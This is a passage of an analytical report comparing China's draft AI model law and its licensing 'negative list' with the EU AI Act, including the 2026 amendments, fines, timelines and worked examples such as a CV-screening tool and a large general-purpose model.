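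## How the negative list compares with the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the model law. Both texts name the riskier kinds of AI and put lighter duties on the rest. Jason Zhou wrote in DigiChina's forum in August 2023 that the model law's risk-based approach was somewhat like the EU's. The biggest difference is that the model law requires a company to ask the state for permission for AI on the list, while under the EU Act the company usually checks its own product and then sells it.

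### The parts of the EU Act

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a consolidated text of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices outright, including manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting crime from personality profiles alone. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The newest bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

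High-risk AI is legal but must meet the Act's main safety requirements. Some systems are high-risk because they form part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. The lung-cancer tool would probably be one of these. Others are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

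A provider can avoid the high-risk label for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and still register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exception.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. For seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider does this itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has followed official technical standards or specifications. For products, the provider follows the procedure in the safety laws that cover them. Providers must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database.

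The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which roughly correspond to the model law's foundation models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

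The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models; disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
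| Bans on generating intimate images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products | 2 August 2028 |

The July amendments postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for products. They did not formally postpone the articles on conformity assessment and registration, but these have little effect until the rules defining high-risk AI apply. As of early December 2026, the part of the Act that most resembles the negative list is therefore not yet operating.

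If a system is already on the market when the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Version 1.0 of the model law has no comparable protection for existing products.

### State permission and self-assessment

Both systems require technical documentation, a quality management system and human oversight. A Chinese company with a listed product would therefore do much of the same work as its European competitor, then wait up to 55 days for a decision that might be a refusal. A European company that assesses itself has no such wait, though the preparation could easily take longer than 55 days.

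A licence has the advantage that someone other than the seller looks at the product before the public is exposed to it. Under self-assessment, a careless provider can declare that its system complies, and the authorities may find the mistake only after it has done harm. The European Commission can tighten the rules by extending outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, after considering how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough assessors.

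The rules on updates also differ. The EU requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change in the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider can avoid reassessment for expected changes by describing them in advance. Version 1.0 requires a new licence application whenever a change alters the risks, a rule that could apply to far more updates.

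The two differ most on research. The EU Act exempts it, so a European company can build a high-risk system and test it in the laboratory without telling anyone, whereas version 1.0 requires a licence before work on listed AI begins. The exemption makes sense for a system that is dangerous only when people use it, but less so for a model that could cause harm during testing or be stolen before release. Requiring a licence before research is useful for such models, but version 1.0 would require one for everything on the list.

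### Who writes the categories

The EU's legislators wrote the high-risk categories into the Act, including specific uses such as software that analyses and filters job applications. The Commission can add uses only within the Act's eight high-risk areas, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a new area would take new legislation. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided overall protection does not fall.

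The model law would let the National AI Office decide every entry on the negative list. The office could respond to a new danger faster than the EU, which had to amend its Act to ban apps that undress people in photographs. But Chinese companies would have to wait for the office to publish its list, while the EU's high-risk categories have been public since 2024.

The grounds for listing differ too. The EU Act's grounds are health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The model law's grounds would include those individual interests as well as national security, economic order and the AI's importance to development. Software that controls a power grid could be on both lists. An algorithm that trades shares could go on the Chinese list as a danger to economic order, but it fits none of the Annex III areas.

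The EU defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Article 23 of version 1.0 covers how severe the harm would be if someone attacked or misused the AI, but not how likely that is. A regulator following it literally could put a very secure system on the negative list because a breach would have severe consequences.

Version 1.0 has no tier of banned uses, as Hunter Dorwart observed. A company could therefore apply for a licence for a social-scoring system that the EU would prohibit, or just file the system if it was not on the negative list. Article 14, in DigiChina's translation, does prohibit certain content and conduct, including obscene material and violations of privacy. An app that makes nude images of real people would break those rules. But the general fining provision does not cover Article 14, so the authorities would have to use other laws to impose a fine.

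### Foreign companies and fines

The EU Act has no nationality condition. Foreign providers can sell high-risk systems and general-purpose models in the EU, usually after appointing a representative there. The model law is about as open to foreign providers of unlisted AI, but only Chinese entities led by a Chinese citizen can get a licence for listed AI, so deciding what to list would be a matter of industrial policy as well as safety.

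The table below applies the maximum fines to a small company and a very large one. It converts 50 million yuan to about €6 million and assumes that the model law counts worldwide revenue, which the text does not specify.

| Breach | Annual revenue of €10 million | Annual revenue of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practice | €700,000 | €700 million |
| EU: high-risk requirements | €300,000 | €300 million |
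| Model law: listed AI without a licence | €400,000 | €400 million |
| Model law: serious breach of other duties | About €6 million | €400 million |

For the large company, the EU's highest fine is much bigger than the model law's, but it applies only to banned practices. For high-risk AI, the model law's maximum is somewhat higher. The small company could face a larger fine under the model law, because the EU caps fines for small firms at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue. Version 1.0 has no such rule, although its regulator would have to keep fines proportionate.

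### Whether the negative list is lighter

Zhou Hui hoped that a list would leave room for innovation, but the model law treats AI on the list more strictly than the EU Act does.

Both versions of the model law would place heavier duties than the EU Act on ordinary software that is not on the negative list, such as a spam filter. Under the EU Act, the filter's provider has no specific duties beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. Version 1.0 of the model law would require the provider to file, keep risk records and audit the product. Version 2.0 would drop the filing requirement for services with few users, but general duties would remain.

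The model law could be less burdensome than the EU AI Act for AI that the EU classifies as high-risk but the Chinese regulator leaves off the negative list. A short list would spare many companies with such AI from demanding requirements, while a long one would leave the model law more burdensome than the Act in almost every area.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. Annex III of the Act lists this use as high-risk, and the exception for low-risk systems would almost certainly not apply, because ranking people by their personal characteristics is profiling. From 2 December 2027, the company must meet the high-risk requirements, carry out its own assessment of the software and register it before launch, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval. If it launches the software before that date, the requirements apply only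 after a significant design change, which gives it an incentive to launch early.

Adding a feature that reads emotions from video interviews could bring the tool under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which already applies.

Under the model law, how a CV-screening tool is regulated depends on the negative list, which has not been written. The main danger of such a tool is that it unfairly rejects people while working as its developer intended. Article 23 focuses on attacks and misuse, so the regulator would have little reason to list the tool unless it was worried about theft of applicants' data. The company would probably launch first and file afterwards. Under version 2.0, it might not file at all if only a few hundred employers used the tool.

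An AI hiring tool would still have to guard against discrimination. But version 1.0 gives the right to an explanation to the AI's users, which here seems to mean the employers, so a rejected applicant might have no right to ask why. China's personal information law already has provisions on harmful automated decisions, though as of 2023 Dorwart knew of no case in which the authorities had enforced them.

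If the regulator listed recruitment software, the company would need a licence before developing the tool and permission to release it. The same product could therefore face much less or much more control than in Europe, and the draft does not determine which.

### A large general-purpose model

Suppose a company plans to train a model using 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sell access to it. Under the EU Act, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold. It may argue that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Act does not require approval before release.

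If the model keeps its classification, the company must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. The company has these duties even if it releases the model as free open source. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

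The model law's duties for foundation-model developers would apply even to foundation models that are not on the negative list. The EU's rules are more precise about what to test, but they do not require an outside body to supervise development.

If foundation models were on the negative list, the company could not begin training one without a licence, and would probably need to apply again for a more capable successor. The importance of these models to the economy is an argument for listing them. But the drafters gave foundation models their own article, so they probably did not expect every one to need a licence. The list could cover only the most powerful models, or it could be broad enough that a university would need permission to train a small one.

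### How Chinese scholars judge the EU model

In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications value the EU's effort to combine government supervision with companies' own knowledge, but argue that China should not copy its emphasis on safety. In their view, Europe lags in AI and uses strict rules partly to protect its own companies from foreign technology giants. China is trying to catch up with the United States, so they want Chinese law to give developers more room.

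They also object to fixed risk grades. They argue that a self-driving car may be dangerous today and much safer once the technology and roads improve, but the high-risk label could hold it back. They would grade each use by its setting and revise the grade over time. Self-driving cars are not an ideal example, because the EU leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle laws. The Commission can also remove uses from Annex III that have become safer, though this takes a formal amendment, and the Commission may be reluctant to take responsibility for it.

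The warning that the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation could catch ordinary shopping recommendations is less convincing. The ban applies only if a system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Recommending shoes that someone might like does not normally meet these conditions.

Xu and Zhang criticise the Act's reach over foreign companies as protectionist, yet they recommend that China's law cover foreign AI activities that affect Chinese interests. Article 2 of the model law would already do so. They also worry that companies will use their superior knowledge to shape the rules in their favour, and suggest outside audits as a remedy. A state licence would also address that worry, but it would fit badly with their wish to give developers more room.

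They complain that expensive compliance may drive technology companies to invest elsewhere. They do not single out smaller firms, but compliance is likely to burden those firms most, because a company with 10 employees cannot spread the cost of documentation and legal advice over thousands of customers.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledge that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules and extended several concessions for small firms, including the lower limit on most fines, to somewhat larger ones. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's risk-based approach.

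Some European critics disagree. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. That is a little harsh, since lower fines and finished standards would help a small company. But the Act keeps most of the requirements that make a high-risk system expensive, and a company selling CV-screening software will have to meet them from December 2027.
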